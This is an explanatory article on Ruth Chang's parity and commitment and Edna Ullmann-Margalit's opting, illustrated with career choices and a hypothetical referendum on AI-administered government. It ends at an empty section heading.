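# Commitment and opting: choosing when reasons run out, and whether a society could decide to value an AI-administered life

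## Choices that reasons do not settle

Commitment and opting are two ideas from the philosophy of practical reason, the field that studies how people decide what to do. Both concern a person who has thought about her options as carefully as she can and still cannot work out from her reasons which one to take. The American philosopher Ruth Chang developed the idea of commitment. The Israeli philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit used the word "opting" for decisions so large that they change the person who makes them. Both philosophers had in mind individuals choosing careers, countries and families. Citizens voting on whether to hand their country's administration to artificial intelligence would face the same difficulty on a larger scale, and some of them might hope to resolve it by deciding to become people who value the result.

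### Reasons and their weight

In this literature, a reason is a fact that "counts in favour of" doing something. The phrase comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) uses it to distinguish the reasons that favour an act from the reasons that move people to act. Suppose a tax on sugary drinks would reduce child obesity. That fact is a reason for a finance minister to introduce the tax. If she introduces it because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks, his profits explain what she did, but they do not count in favour of her doing it as minister. From here on, "reason" means only the kind that favours an act.

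Most reasons are partial. If a joke is funny, that is a reason to tell it, and if it will embarrass someone in the room, that is a reason not to. If the embarrassment outweighs the fun, the speaker ought not to tell it. If neither reason outweighs or otherwise defeats the other, he may tell it, but it is not true that he ought to. Weight is a metaphor with limits. The force of a reason can vary with context, two reasons together do not always have the force of their sum, and some philosophers think that certain reasons cannot be compared at all.

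### A calculation with fixed values

Decision theorists assign each outcome a number, its utility, which measures how strongly the chooser prefers it. To find an act's expected utility, they multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. The rational act is the one with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk.

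| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 (dry, but carrying it) | 5 (dry, but carrying it) | 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0 (wet) | 10 (dry, hands free) | 4 |

Leaving the umbrella has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Taking it yields 5 whatever the weather, so the walker should take it.

The encyclopedia then changes the numbers but keeps the walker's ranking of the outcomes the same. Walking dry with free hands is now worth 8, walking dry with the umbrella 4, and getting wet 2. Taking the umbrella yields 4 and leaving it yields 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the advice is now to leave it. The advice changes because she minds getting wet less than before. Carrying the umbrella was halfway between the worst outcome and the best, but it is now only a third of the way up, and a 40 per cent chance of the best outcome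 is worth more than that.

What a person should do therefore depends on how much she cares about each outcome, and the calculation needs one set of utilities that stays the same while she decides, as it usually does. Oxford University Press's *Transformative choice and "Big Decisions"* gives the weekly grocery list as a case that the standard method handles well, because the shopper has fairly stable tastes and some idea of prices, and can adjust when money is short or she is tired of a dish. But if leaving the umbrella at home gradually changed a walker's utilities from the first set to the second, she should take it according to the values she has this morning, but not according to the values she would end up with. The formula works with either set of utilities but doesn't determine which one to use.

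### Picking

The shopper with her list faces a different problem at the shelf, where a dozen identical boxes of cornflakes stand in a row. Ullmann-Margalit and the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser named this problem in their 1977 paper *Picking and Choosing*. *Picking vs. Choosing*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, reports that they define choosing as taking an option because of differences in one's preferences, and picking as taking one when there are no such differences. The shopper has a reason to take a box, since she would rather have one than go without, but she has no reason to take any particular box. If one cost a penny less, she would have a reason to prefer it and would be choosing instead of picking.

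Ullmann-Margalit later described picking as the realm of "small" decisions. In *Opting*, an essay from 1984–85, she explains that a decision is small when the preferences are symmetrical, and that the stakes may still be high. *Changing one's mind* (Ben-Menahem 2020) retells a case from the 1977 paper in which someone stands before two doors that look exactly alike, with a treasure behind one of them. It matters a great deal which door she opens, but nothing she knows favours either, so it is perfectly rational for her to open one at random. In another case, a traveller could find reasons to prefer one hotel by comparing several in detail, but books one without the comparison to save time and effort. This is picking only in a looser sense, because the reasons exist and the traveller chooses not to look for them.

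None of these cases is a failure of rationality. A hungry person facing identical tins of food can reasonably grab the nearest, and would be making a mistake to starve for lack of a reason to prefer one. Sunstein thinks it sometimes makes sense for government officials to pick too. Picking is quick, and it loses nothing when the options really are equivalent.

### Decisions that are large and lopsided

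A person deciding whether to emigrate faces a different kind of choice from the shopper's. The job abroad pays better, her parents are growing old at home, she prefers the politics abroad, and she will never be as funny in the new language. The options differ in almost every respect she cares about, and deciding by coin toss would be strange.

The considerations on each side may be so unlike each other that she can weigh them with full information and still find no winner. Emigrating may also change how much each consideration matters to her. Ten years on, she may think in the new language and find it hard to recall her old worries about it. These are separate problems, since she could face the first even if her values never changed, and the second even if her current values gave a clear answer.

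Some people emigrate partly because they want it to change them. Ullmann-Margalit mentions the Zionist pioneers who went to Palestine in the 1920s to become the new kind of Jew that their ideals described.

The example philosophers now use most is having a child. It is L. A. Paul's standard case, and her 2014 book *Transformative Experience* revived interest in the subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes her view that nobody can know beforehand what being a parent will be like for them, and that parenthood tends to rearrange a person's preferences around the child. Several philosophers dispute the first claim. Elizabeth Harman, for example, argues that helping to bring up a much younger sibling, or watching a close friend become a parent, provides at least some evidence of what it will be like.

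The second half is harder to dismiss, as a story in Ullmann-Margalit's *Big Decisions* (2006) shows. A man put off having children because his friends had all become boring when they had theirs. In the end he had a child and became boring in just the way he had feared, but he was happy and seems to have approved of the person he had become. He had predicted the change correctly, so ignorance was not the problem. The change counted against having the child under his old values but not under his new ones. Ullmann-Margalit asks whether he decided rightly, who is asking that question, and on whose behalf anyone could answer it.

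The decision theorist Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person choosing for a changed self should first estimate what that self is likely to prefer. If 95 per cent of new parents wished they were childless again, for example, a prospective parent should think it 95 per cent likely that she would too. She should then combine the values of her past, present and future selves into a single weighted scale and choose the option that ranks highest on it. Paul objects that this treats a person's future selves like a committee of strangers, and that it assumes someone can compare the strength of one self's preferences with another's. The person must also set the weights using her present values, so some of the original difficulty returns.

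### Two proposals

In *Hard Choices* (2017), Chang holds that when weighing reasons yields no winner, the options are often "on a par", meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. A person can then commit herself to some feature of one option, such as the intellectual excitement of a career in philosophy. By putting her will behind that feature, she can create a new reason that may make this the option she has most reason to take.

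Ullmann-Margalit considers decisions that change the person who makes them. She holds that someone who knowingly makes a big, irrevocable decision replaces her "rationality base", the beliefs and values from which one can work out what is rational for her to do, with one she cannot know in advance. Such a person opts, because the ordinary notion of a best choice does not apply to her decision. Ullmann-Margalit leaves open whether she can at least opt reasonably.

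### A vote on two charters

Imagine a country that holds a referendum on a law giving an AI system control of its budgets, regulation and public services. If the law passes, citizens will live an AI-administered life, in which AI systems make most of the public decisions that elected or appointed people make now. The law exists in two drafts, the recallable charter and the permanent charter, which are identical except that only the recallable charter lets citizens later vote to take the powers back.

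No government has gone nearly that far, though some have started to delegate work to AI. The United Arab Emirates intends to move half of its federal government's operations and services to AI agents within two years, according to Le Fil IA's *L'IA à base d'agents dans l'administration entre dans le dur* (2026), and its officials are still drawing up rules on which tasks an agent may take over. Aldane (2026) reports in *Estonia set to be first country to create digital identities* that Estonia plans to issue digital identities to AI agents so that it can track their decisions. Unlike these governments, the imaginary country asks its citizens to decide on the whole arrangement and, in one draft, bars them from changing it later.

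Opponents of the charter point out that people in this country like arguing about their own budget and being able to throw out whoever got it wrong. Many supporters concede this, and concede that the charter may well look like a loss by the values most citizens hold today. They answer, "We will become people who value this."

That sentence could be a forecast, like the story of the boring father: after some years under AI administration, citizens' values will shift and they will be glad of it. It could also be a resolution, closer to devoting oneself to a cause. Citizens would decide now to stand for something the charter offers, perhaps even-handed treatment by officials who have no friends to favour, and would claim to have given themselves a reason they did not have before. A forecast may turn out false, and even a true one justifies little by itself, because people also learn to approve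 of arrangements forced on them. A resolution does not depend on predicting the future correctly, but someone has to make it, and it is not obvious that a country can.

Ullmann-Margalit confined her account to personal decisions and expressly left out those that people make in an official role and that mainly affect others, such as a statesman's decision to go to war. A vote on the charter fits neither description well, because each voter is deciding about both her own life and everyone else's.

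### Rational, wise, legitimate

Whether the vote is rational and whether it is wise are separate questions. Its rationality depends on the citizens' own beliefs and values. Ullmann-Margalit, following the social theorist Jon Elster, takes a rational act to be the best way of satisfying a person's desires given her beliefs, where the beliefs rest on a suitable amount of evidence and both the beliefs and the desires are consistent. Whether the vote is wise depends on how good the charter really is for the country. Voters who relied on a careful but mistaken audit of the AI system could vote rationally but unwisely.

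Legitimacy is the standing that gives a decision or a government a right to rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes it from several things people often confuse with it. The sociologist Max Weber used the word for people's belief in a regime, but a government can enjoy that belief and still lack legitimacy in the sense used here. Similarly, an AI system that everyone obeyed would have authority in fact, but not necessarily by right. On John Rawls's view, legitimacy also demands less than justice, so institutions can be legitimate but unjust. A fair referendum might therefore give a mediocre AI administrator a right to rule, while a superb one installed by cabinet decree might lack that right even if the decree was wise.

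Philosophers disagree about where the right to rule comes from. John Locke held that nobody comes under another's political power without consenting, expressly or tacitly, and that even consent cannot license a government to set aside natural law. For the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, an authority is normally justified if people comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. A very capable AI administrator might pass Raz's test before anyone had voted for it. On Locke's view its competence could not be enough, and even a large majority in the referendum would leave open what the outvoted had consented to. Raz's test is also hard to apply to this charter, because it depends on reasons the citizens already have, while the supporters appeal to values the citizens have yet to acquire.

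## Parity: options that are neither better, worse nor equal

Chang's proposal applies only when two options are on a par, so it depends on whether options ever are. Most people assume that if two things are comparable, either one is better or they are equally good. Chang calls this the Trichotomy Thesis and argues against it using the example of choosing a dessert.

### The sorbet and the pie

A diner tastes a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie. All that matters to her choice is which tastes better to her right now. In *Hard Choices*, Chang argues in five steps that the desserts may not stand in any of the three usual relations:

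1. The pie tastes neither better nor worse to her than the sorbet.
2. The pie with whipped cream tastes better to her than the plain pie.
3. The pie with whipped cream does not taste better to her than the sorbet.
4. So the plain pie and the sorbet are not equally tasty.
5. So the plain pie is not better than the sorbet, not worse than it and not equal to it.

The first premise is the diner's verdict after tasting both. The second requires a definite improvement, so if one dollop of cream is too little for her to notice, she can add another and a pinch of cinnamon. The third premise is the surprising one. The cream makes the pie nicer, but the pie is still warm and sweet and the sorbet cold and tart, so she may still find that neither tastes better.

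Step 4 works by substitution. If the pie and the sorbet were equally tasty, either could replace the other in any comparison of tastiness. By the second premise, pie with cream tastes better than plain pie, so it would also taste better than the sorbet, which contradicts the third premise. In symbols, A+ ≻ A and A = B together imply A+ ≻ B, where A is the pie, A+ is the pie with cream, B is the sorbet and ≻ means "is better than". So the pie and the sorbet are not equally tasty, and the first premise already rules out either being tastier than the other.

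One way to resist is to loosen the idea of equality. The philosopher Nien-hê Hsieh suggests that values come in clumps and two options are equally good if they belong to the same clump. The sorbet could then be equal to both pies even though one pie is better than the other. Chang (2005), in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, replies that this is not "equality as we know it."

The premises must all compare the desserts in the same respect, which Chang calls the covering consideration. Whether the cream makes the pie more filling, for example, is irrelevant to an argument about taste. For large decisions, the covering consideration may be just a list of factors. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, suggests that "goodness as a career" might cover pay, interest, colleagues and time for family.

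### An extra thousand dollars

The same argument works for careers. Suppose a particular career in corporate law is neither better nor worse for someone than a particular career in philosophy. Adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary makes the legal career slightly better, but it does not seem to make it better than the philosophy career. If the two careers had been equally good, the raise would have made the legal career the better one.

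The diner is the authority on what tastes good to her, but nobody has that kind of authority on which career is better. Chang therefore adds a version of the argument that does not rely on a verdict about any particular pair. It starts with a legal career that pays so badly that it is worse than the philosophical one, and raises the salary a dollar at a time until the legal career is better. Chang assumes that a single dollar cannot turn a worse career into a better one. At some salary in between, then, the legal career is neither better nor worse than the philosophical one. Nor can the two be exactly equal, because then fifty cents more would make the legal career better and fifty cents less would make it worse, so a single dollar could turn a worse career into a better one after all.

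### Bias and magnitude

Showing that the three usual relations fail does not show that a fourth one holds. Chang's account of parity starts from the difference in value between two options. This difference may have a bias, meaning it favours one option, and a magnitude, or size, even if no unit exists to measure it. The difference in taste between sorbet and a saucer of mud is large and favours the sorbet. The difference between two identical bowls of sorbet is zero. According to Chang, the difference between sorbet and pie is real but favours neither.

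| Relation of A to B | Bias | Magnitude above zero | Example (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Yes, towards A | Yes | Sorbet, mud |
| Worse | Yes, towards B | Yes | Mud, sorbet |
| Equally good | No | No | Two identical bowls of sorbet |
| On a par | No | Yes | Sorbet, apple pie |

Incomparable options have no row because, on Chang's view, there is no difference in value between them, not even a difference of zero. She thinks people overlook the fourth row because they picture values as weights, which can only be heavier, lighter or equal. Pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, but the diner can still compare them, since a thimbleful of sorbet is clearly worse than a generous slice of pie. With ordinary helpings, it may be that neither dessert is better overall, yet the two aren't equal. The table doesn't prove this. A defender of the Trichotomy Thesis will say that a difference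 favouring neither side must be zero, and Chang answers with the small-improvement argument.

Parity also behaves differently from the other three relations. It is symmetric, unlike "better than" and "worse than", so if the pie is on a par with the sorbet, the sorbet is on a par with the pie. It is also irreflexive, unlike equality, meaning that nothing is on a par with itself. A slice of pie has zero difference in tastiness from itself, so the relation is equality.

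Finally, parity is nontransitive, meaning that it does not always carry over from one pair to the next. The pie with cream is on a par with the sorbet, and the sorbet is on a par with the plain pie, but the pie with cream is better than the plain pie. The other two properties also rule out transitivity. If parity were transitive, pie being on a par with sorbet and sorbet being on a par with pie would imply that pie is on a par with itself.

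*Hard Choices* therefore argues that a small advantage in one respect need not make an option better overall when the options are on a par in every other respect, contrary to a familiar rule of thumb. If law pays slightly more than another career but the two are otherwise on a par, law need not be the better career overall.

### Whether people judge this way

For decades philosophers relied on their own intuitions about these cases. In *Hard cases of comparison*, Messerli and Reuter (2016) tested those intuitions on people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They asked 99 people to compare a successful career as a lawyer with one as an artist, then the law career plus two extra holidays with the art career, and lastly the law career with and without the extra holidays. Another 97 people answered the same questions about jobs at two similar law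 firms.

Of the 92 people who ranked neither firm above the other, 78 switched to the firm that offered extra holidays. Of the 42 who ranked neither law nor art above the other, only 9 switched to law, and the other 33 stayed with "neither better nor worse". People evidently treat the two kinds of choice differently.

Only 20 of those 33 also agreed that law with the extra holidays was better than law without them, and so made every judgement that Chang's argument needs. They were about half of those who had ranked neither career higher at the start, and a fifth of everyone asked. In a second study, people chose between going out with friends and playing sport, and the improvement was a dollar added to the evening with friends. Of those who began with "neither", 60 per cent stuck to it, and 71 per cent of these agreed that the dollar made the evening better.

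In *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice*, Reuter and Messerli (2017) found that the answers vary with the stakes. They asked 151 people to name two drinks, two events or two courses of study that they could not rank, and then offered a 5 per cent discount on one of them. Among those the discount did not sway, 17 of 29 agreed that a discounted course was better than the same course at full price, but only 6 of 21 agreed about drinks and 3 of 14 about events. When the researchers asked a new group only whether a discounted option was better than the same option at full price, at least 85 per cent preferred the discount in every case. Most people therefore think a discount is an improvement, but many deny it straight after answering "neither" twice, perhaps from inattention or a wish to be consistent.

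A poll cannot show that a judgement is correct, and Chang needs only one sound case. Still, few people made all the judgements about drinks, which is awkward for her because she thinks the argument is safest when it concerns simple tastes. The questionnaires also did not offer "I don't know" as an answer, so some people who answered "neither better nor worse" may only have been unsure.

### Ignorance

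According to the legal philosopher Donald Regan, either one option in a hard choice is better or the two are equal, but the chooser may be unable to tell which. This would easily explain the third premise. If she has no idea whether law is much better or much worse than philosophy, an extra $1,000 will not settle which is better.

Chang replies with a choice between coffee and tea. The drinker has tasted both and knows everything relevant to which she likes better. Suppose she finds neither better, and a slightly more fragrant tea still doesn't seem better to her than the coffee. A sceptic would then have to claim that she can't know her own preference.

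Where the chooser has no such authority, Chang (2012), in *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?*, appeals to practical certainty, which is as much confidence as the decision calls for. In Chang's example, someone walking to the bus can be sure enough that she switched off the kitchen light, but she might need to be surer about the gas stove. Similarly, an appointments committee might read everything two candidates have written, consult widely and conclude that neither has shown more philosophical talent. Chang thinks this gives the committee positive evidence that neither is better, and that anyone who disagrees must explain why careful people keep making the same mistake.

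The committee example is less convincing than the coffee example. The committee might show that any difference in talent is small, or hard to detect, without showing that there is none. Chang herself calls her grounds for doubting the ignorance view "by no means conclusive".

### Incomparability

Raz accepts the small-improvement argument but concludes from it that the options are incomparable. If "incomparable" meant "neither better, worse nor equal", he would be right by definition. Chang asks her readers to imagine people who recognise only "better" and "worse". They would call two equally good things incomparable, which would be a mistake about comparability, not just an odd use of the word. People who recognise only "better", "worse" and "equal" may be making a similar mistake.

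Chang uses what she calls the Chaining Argument to show that some of these options are comparable. Suppose Mozart and Michelangelo are not equally creative, but neither is more creative than the other. Mozart is certainly more creative than Talentlessi, an invented and very bad sculptor, so those two are comparable. Suppose Talentlessi then improves in tiny steps, each in a single respect, until he is as good as Michelangelo. Chang holds that no such step could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If so, Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too.

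Boot (2008), in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, challenges the chain with a numerical example in which careers are scored on salary and working environment, in that order. Career A scores 10 and 5, career B scores 5 and 10, and career C scores 1 and 5. C is worse than B on both counts, so comparing them requires no weighing. If C's salary score is raised step by step towards A's, then once it passes 5, C is better than B on salary but still worse on environment. Comparing them now requires a trade-off, and Raz and Chang disagree about whether anyone can make it. Chang had already limited her principle to cases where the chooser can balance one respect against the other. Boot replies that starting the chain with such a case assumes what the chain was supposed to prove. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, adds that the argument relies illicitly on the vagueness of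 "is comparable with".

Chang's other objection is that people choose careers as rational agents, which she thinks they could not do if the careers were incomparable. Raz disagrees, saying that if a pear and a banana are incomparable, wanting the pear is enough to make choosing it rational. *Hard Choices* argues that if the desire was relevant from the start, he has counted it twice, and if it was not, he has switched to a different choice in which desires matter. Chang's objection depends on the assumption that a rational choice requires a comparison. Raz thinks the option only has to be eligible, meaning that reason does not rule it out.

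Messerli and Reuter also asked 71 people who had ranked neither law nor architecture higher how many extra days of holiday would persuade them to choose one of the two. The average was about nine. They reasoned that if the careers were incomparable, people would be responding only to the holidays, so those who valued holidays more would ask for fewer days. They found almost no such correlation (r = −0.07) and took this to favour comparability. But people who value holidays more should need fewer days even if the careers are on a par, because each day is worth more to them, so the result is little help in deciding between the two views.

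### Vagueness

The philosopher John Broome offers a third explanation, that "better than" is vague. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. In the same way, it may be neither true nor false that law is better than philosophy, whereas on Chang's view it is plainly false. Broome's explanation fits the salary that rises a dollar at a time, because there is no exact dollar at which the comparison changes, just as there is no exact hair at which a man stops being bald.

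Chang answers that a stipulation can settle a borderline case of baldness but not a hard choice. If a barber counts a borderline man as bald when setting prices, there is nothing more to learn about the man's head. But someone who stipulates that philosophy is the better career still has to work out which career to take. Reuter and Messerli quote Chang's claim that a coin flip "cannot appropriately determine" the answer. In *Hard Choices*, Chang argues that if the matter were indeterminate, settling it arbitrarily would always be rational, and the choice would stop being hard.

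Many people are less troubled by a coin toss than Chang is. Among those whom a discount had not swayed, 52 per cent thought a coin toss was an appropriate way to choose between drinks or between courses, and 79 per cent thought so for events. These figures did not differ significantly from those for people whom the discount had swayed. The stakes mattered more. When Reuter and Messerli asked about choosing between two countries to live in, 75 per cent accepted a coin toss for a one-year stay and 50 per cent for 25 years. Chang's claim is about what people ought to do, so the survey cannot refute it, but it suggests that some of the unease about tossing a coin comes from the size of the decision rather than from how the options compare.

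Settling hard choices arbitrarily can also leave someone worse off over a series of choices. Suppose she picks philosophy over law with the extra $1,000, and later swaps philosophy for law without the extra $1,000. Each choice was permissible on its own, but she has ended up with a worse career than the one she first turned down. Philosophers call this a value pump. If hard choices were indeterminate and she could settle each one however she liked, nothing would stop her from doing this.

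The pump works against vagueness only if a chooser may forget her earlier stipulations. Once she has ranked philosophy at least as high as the better-paid legal job, she cannot consistently rank the worse-paid legal job above philosophy. Parity needs a similar restriction. Boot reports that Chang stressed this in 2005, arguing that a person may choose either of two equally good options whatever she chose before, but must take her earlier choices into account when the options are on a par.

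### What parity adds for the chooser

Boot thinks that even if parity exists, it makes no practical difference. When one option is better, reason requires the chooser to take it. When two are equally good, it does not matter which she takes. When they are on a par, she may take either, but it matters which because the consequences differ. Raz says the same about incomparable options. Chang had written that parity gives practical reason a "voice" in hard cases. Boot compares this to renaming an untreatable disease, which does not cure it. He adds that choosers must avoid value pumps whether their options are on a par or incomparable, so this restriction does not distinguish parity from incomparability.

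Boot is right if the only reasons are those the chooser starts with, since these leave the choice open under either description. Chang later answered that a person facing options on a par can create a further reason by committing to one of them. Boot thinks Raz had already said most of this about the will. He also worries more about collective decisions than personal ones, because an arbitrary choice can at least help to form a person's identity, while a group usually has no single will that could do the same.

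### Establishing parity

The small-improvement test cannot establish parity by itself, because ignorance, incomparability and vagueness would each produce the same result. Someone who says that law and philosophy are on a par for her has to name the respect in which she is comparing them and keep to it. She needs a reason to think that neither is better, beyond having failed to find out which is. A definite improvement to one career must also fail to make it better than the other; otherwise the two may have been equal.

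The chooser must then show that the careers are comparable. According to *Hard Choices*, it is enough that the options have very different qualities but are "in the same neighbourhood" of value overall. Chang's example is two essays that both deserve a B, one original but poorly developed and the other well written but derivative. Chang concedes that the edges of a neighbourhood are imprecise, and that one B essay may still be better than another. The chooser also needs some reason to think that her difficulty isn't just a borderline case of "better", and such a reason is hard to find when the options are as complicated as two careers, or as human government and government by AI.

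## How a commitment is said to create a reason

Suppose Maya has an offer from a law firm and a place on a doctoral programme in philosophy, and has concluded that the two careers are on a par for her. On most theories of rational choice, her reasons permit either career, and more thought will not reveal another reason that decides between them. Chang thinks Maya can still settle the question by giving herself a reason she did not have before.

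Chang calls this view hybrid voluntarism. It answers the question of what makes a fact a reason. *Grounding practical normativity* (Chang 2013) sorts the older answers into three groups. Externalists hold that some facts simply are reasons, or are reasons because of what is good and bad. Internalists trace reasons to people's desires. Voluntarists trace them to an act of will, either God's or a person's own. Chang's view is a hybrid because she thinks reasons come from two sources. Many are "given" reasons, which hold whatever anyone wills. For example, if a hot poker would burn Maya, she has a reason not to touch it. Others are "will-based" and hold only because of someone's act of will.

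### From weighing to willing

In *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, Chang divides deliberation into two stages. In the first, Maya weighs her given reasons. Law would bring financial security and please her parents, while philosophy would bring intellectual excitement and the chance to teach. She imagines each life in detail, asks people whose judgement she trusts, and checks that a slightly higher salary would not settle the choice. She ends up as sure as the decision requires that the careers are on a par. Her given reasons have, in Chang's phrase, "run out".

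In the second stage, Maya puts her will behind a feature of one career, say the intellectual excitement of philosophy. She takes a stand for it, as people do when they commit themselves to a cause or a child. The excitement is now a will-based reason for her to become a philosopher. She then considers all her reasons together, old and new, and may find that she has most reason to choose philosophy. But how much the new reason adds is a further question, and Chang allows that someone's given and will-based reasons together might still favour neither option.

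Maya already weighed the excitement in the first stage, so she may seem to be counting it twice, the mistake Chang accuses Raz of making about the pear. Chang replies with an analogy from physics. An apple can exert both a gravitational and an electromagnetic force on another object, and these are two forces because they have different sources. Likewise, one fact can be two reasons if one comes from how things are and the other from what Maya wills. The analogy shows how two reasons could have the same content, but Chang has to argue separately that the will is a source of reasons.

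Maya wills a feature of philosophy, not the career itself. Chang rejects the simpler idea that willing an option always adds to the case for it, because of choices between evils. Someone who must either betray a friend or let a stranger suffer might make the second option worse by willing the stranger's suffering. The feature must also be something that could favour the option, so Maya cannot ordinarily turn the colour of her shoes into a reason to study philosophy. But it need not have mattered to her before. In Chang's example, someone torn between philosophy and the trapeze makes a reason out of his cousin's whim that he join the circus, though he had earlier treated the whim as irrelevant.

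A person's given reasons limit what her will can do. If the first stage had shown that law was the better career, Maya could not have changed that by willing. In her 2009 paper, Chang holds that a person can create a will-based reason only if her given reasons leave the choice open. By 2013, she also allows a person to create one when one option is better, but by no definite amount. In that case, Maya could narrow law's lead by committing to intellectual excitement, but she could never overturn it. Chang uses this limit to answer the objection that people could justify anything by willing a reason for it.

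No reason guides Maya towards excitement instead of security, either. She may have a given reason to use her will at all, for instance that it is good to have some control over one's life and not leave it to a coin toss. But Chang thinks it makes no sense to ask what reason she has to will one feature rather than another, although an onlooker may judge that she would have done better to will something else. Sceptics are likely to find this the least satisfying part of the account, because no reason guides the decisive step in a careful deliberation.

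### Grounds and triggers

People often change their reasons through ordinary actions. If Maya punches a colleague on the nose, she gains a reason to make amends. Anyone who punches someone has such a reason, under a moral principle that held before Maya threw the punch. In Chang's terms, the punch triggers the reason by meeting the principle's condition, and the principle is the reason's ground, meaning that in virtue of which Maya has it.

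Grounding is different from causing, and Chang compares it to naming a baby. When parents name their son Winston, they make it true that Winston is his name, and no chain of causes has to connect the two facts. Chang thinks naming does not even require a convention, since a castaway alone on an island could name a ball that washed ashore. She claims that Maya makes intellectual excitement a reason in much the same way, without having to meet the condition of any principle.

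Promises create reasons in the same way the punch does. If Maya promises a supervisor that she will start in September, she has a reason to start then, but only because of a principle that people have reason to do what they promise. The supervisor must also have understood and accepted the promise, whereas Maya can commit herself to philosophy without telling anyone. Chang (2020), in *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, goes further and argues that promising gives people no special control over their reasons. A principle gives someone who has promised a reason to keep her word, just as a principle gives a driver a reason to swerve when a boulder falls into the road. Maya can choose whether to make a promise, just as she can choose whether to punch her colleague, but once she has done either, the principle determines what she has reason to do.

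Intentions are easier to confuse with commitments, because neither needs another person. Alonso (2024), in *A Hybrid View of Commitment*, notes that philosophers of action often associate commitment with intention, while writers on ethics associate it mainly with endorsing a norm. Chang (2013), in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, separates intention from commitment with the example of a man who intends to cut off his thumb at noon. He is inconsistent if he does not follow through, but his intention gives him no reason to do it. Intentions can still change someone's reasons indirectly. If Maya gives up her flat because she intends to move to a university town, she has a reason to find somewhere to live.

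Decision theorists also discuss resolute choice, in which a person adopts a plan and sticks to it because she adopted it. A person who does this can avoid the swaps of a value pump. According to *Hard Choices*, a commitment need not depend on anything the person did earlier, and it does not bind her later.

| What Maya does | Does she need someone else? | Effect on her reasons | Does it bind her later? |
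|---|---|---|---|
| Promises to start in September | Yes | Triggers a reason under a standing principle | Yes |
| Intends to start in September | No | None directly, though dropping the plan for no reason would be inconsistent | Only for as long as she keeps the intention |
| Adopts a plan resolutely | No | Her past decision counts in what she should do next | Yes |
| Commits to intellectual excitement | No | Grounds a new reason | No |

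### Chang's three-step argument

Chang still has to show that a commitment grounds a reason rather than just triggering one, as a promise does. Her argument has three steps. She develops it most fully for romantic relationships but intends it to cover personal projects too.

1. A commitment is not a belief, desire, intention or any other familiar state of mind. It is the activity of willing something to be a reason.
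2. Anyone who wills something to be a reason presupposes that she can make it one by doing so.
3. No believable principle could give people a reason on condition that they try to create it, if nobody can create reasons.

Chang defends the first step by elimination, arguing that a commitment is not a belief, a desire or the endorsement of a desire. A person can decide to commit, and her commitment can begin at a particular moment and last for years. Her reasons may permit the commitment without requiring it, and the commitment has to explain why she has reasons she would otherwise lack. Maya cannot simply decide to believe that philosophy has special value, just as she could not decide to believe that 2 + 2 = 5 for a million dollars. She cannot decide to want something either, and people commit themselves to things they do not want, like the middle-aged man who does his morning exercises without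 any desire to. She could decide to endorse one of her desires, but she would then be committed to that desire rather than to philosophy.

The closest rival to Chang's account comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who describes policies of treating certain considerations as reasons when deliberating. Chang objects that such a policy cannot explain how Maya would gain an additional reason. If intellectual excitement does not give her one, she is only pretending that it does. If it does, she has that reason whether or not she adopts the policy.

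Chang illustrates the second step with a lecturer who wants a word for papers that are clearly written, interesting and insightful, and stipulates that "glig" will mean that. This makes sense only if the lecturer supposes that people can give words meanings. Maya likewise supposes that she can make something a reason.

The third step rules out the alternative, that Maya's commitment only triggers a reason, as a punch does. If that were so, nobody could create reasons, yet Maya would get hers by trying to create it. Anyone who understood this could commit only by attempting something she knew to be impossible. Chang finds it incredible that people's reasons could depend on such a confusion, and concludes that if commitments change people's reasons, they do so as grounds.

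Because of that "if", someone who thinks that committing changes only Maya's motivation, and not her reasons, can accept all three steps. The comparison with "glig" does not rule out this view, since a person casting a spell also supposes that spells can work. The philosophers David Chalmers, Sven Ove Hansson and Luke Russell suggested to Chang that a commitment might create a reason indirectly, by producing beliefs or desires that trigger one in the ordinary way. She answers that the connection is too unreliable, because an unhappy wife can be committed to her husband without wanting to help him or thinking their marriage especially valuable. This answer will persuade only those who already agree that the wife has a special reason to help him.

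### Withdrawing a commitment

Maya can withdraw her commitment whenever she likes. If she can no longer stand behind intellectual excitement, she loses her will-based reason and is left with her given reasons. *Hard Choices* says this might happen "even in the next moment", and mentions cold feet before a wedding as a familiar case. The reason lasts only as long as she keeps willing it, though she need not have it constantly in mind.

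Leaving a commitment can still have serious consequences. By the time Maya changes her mind, she may have turned down the law firm, signed a lease and let a supervisor plan a project around her. These affect her given reasons and remain after her commitment ends. Chang points to alimony as the equivalent in marriage. By contrast, a fan who has privately committed himself to a film star can stop without such consequences, because the star never knew about him or relied on him.

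A value pump is also harder to rule out if commitments are this easy to drop. Maya could turn down the better-paid legal job, then withdraw her commitment and accept the worse-paid one. On Chang's view, Maya's earlier choice arguably counts against the swap. Chang also suggests, in a footnote to her 2013 paper on grounding, that someone who changed what she willed every minute for the rest of her life might not count as a unified agent. Neither safeguard comes from the commitment itself. Any stability in Maya's career will come from her history and from the promises and plans she has made around it.

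Will-based reasons also apply only to the person whose commitment creates them, just as a word Maya makes up has its meaning only for her until others adopt it. Chang argues that this must be so, because if Maya's brother could will that intellectual excitement was not a reason for her while she willed that it was, she would both have the reason and lack it.

### Two puzzles

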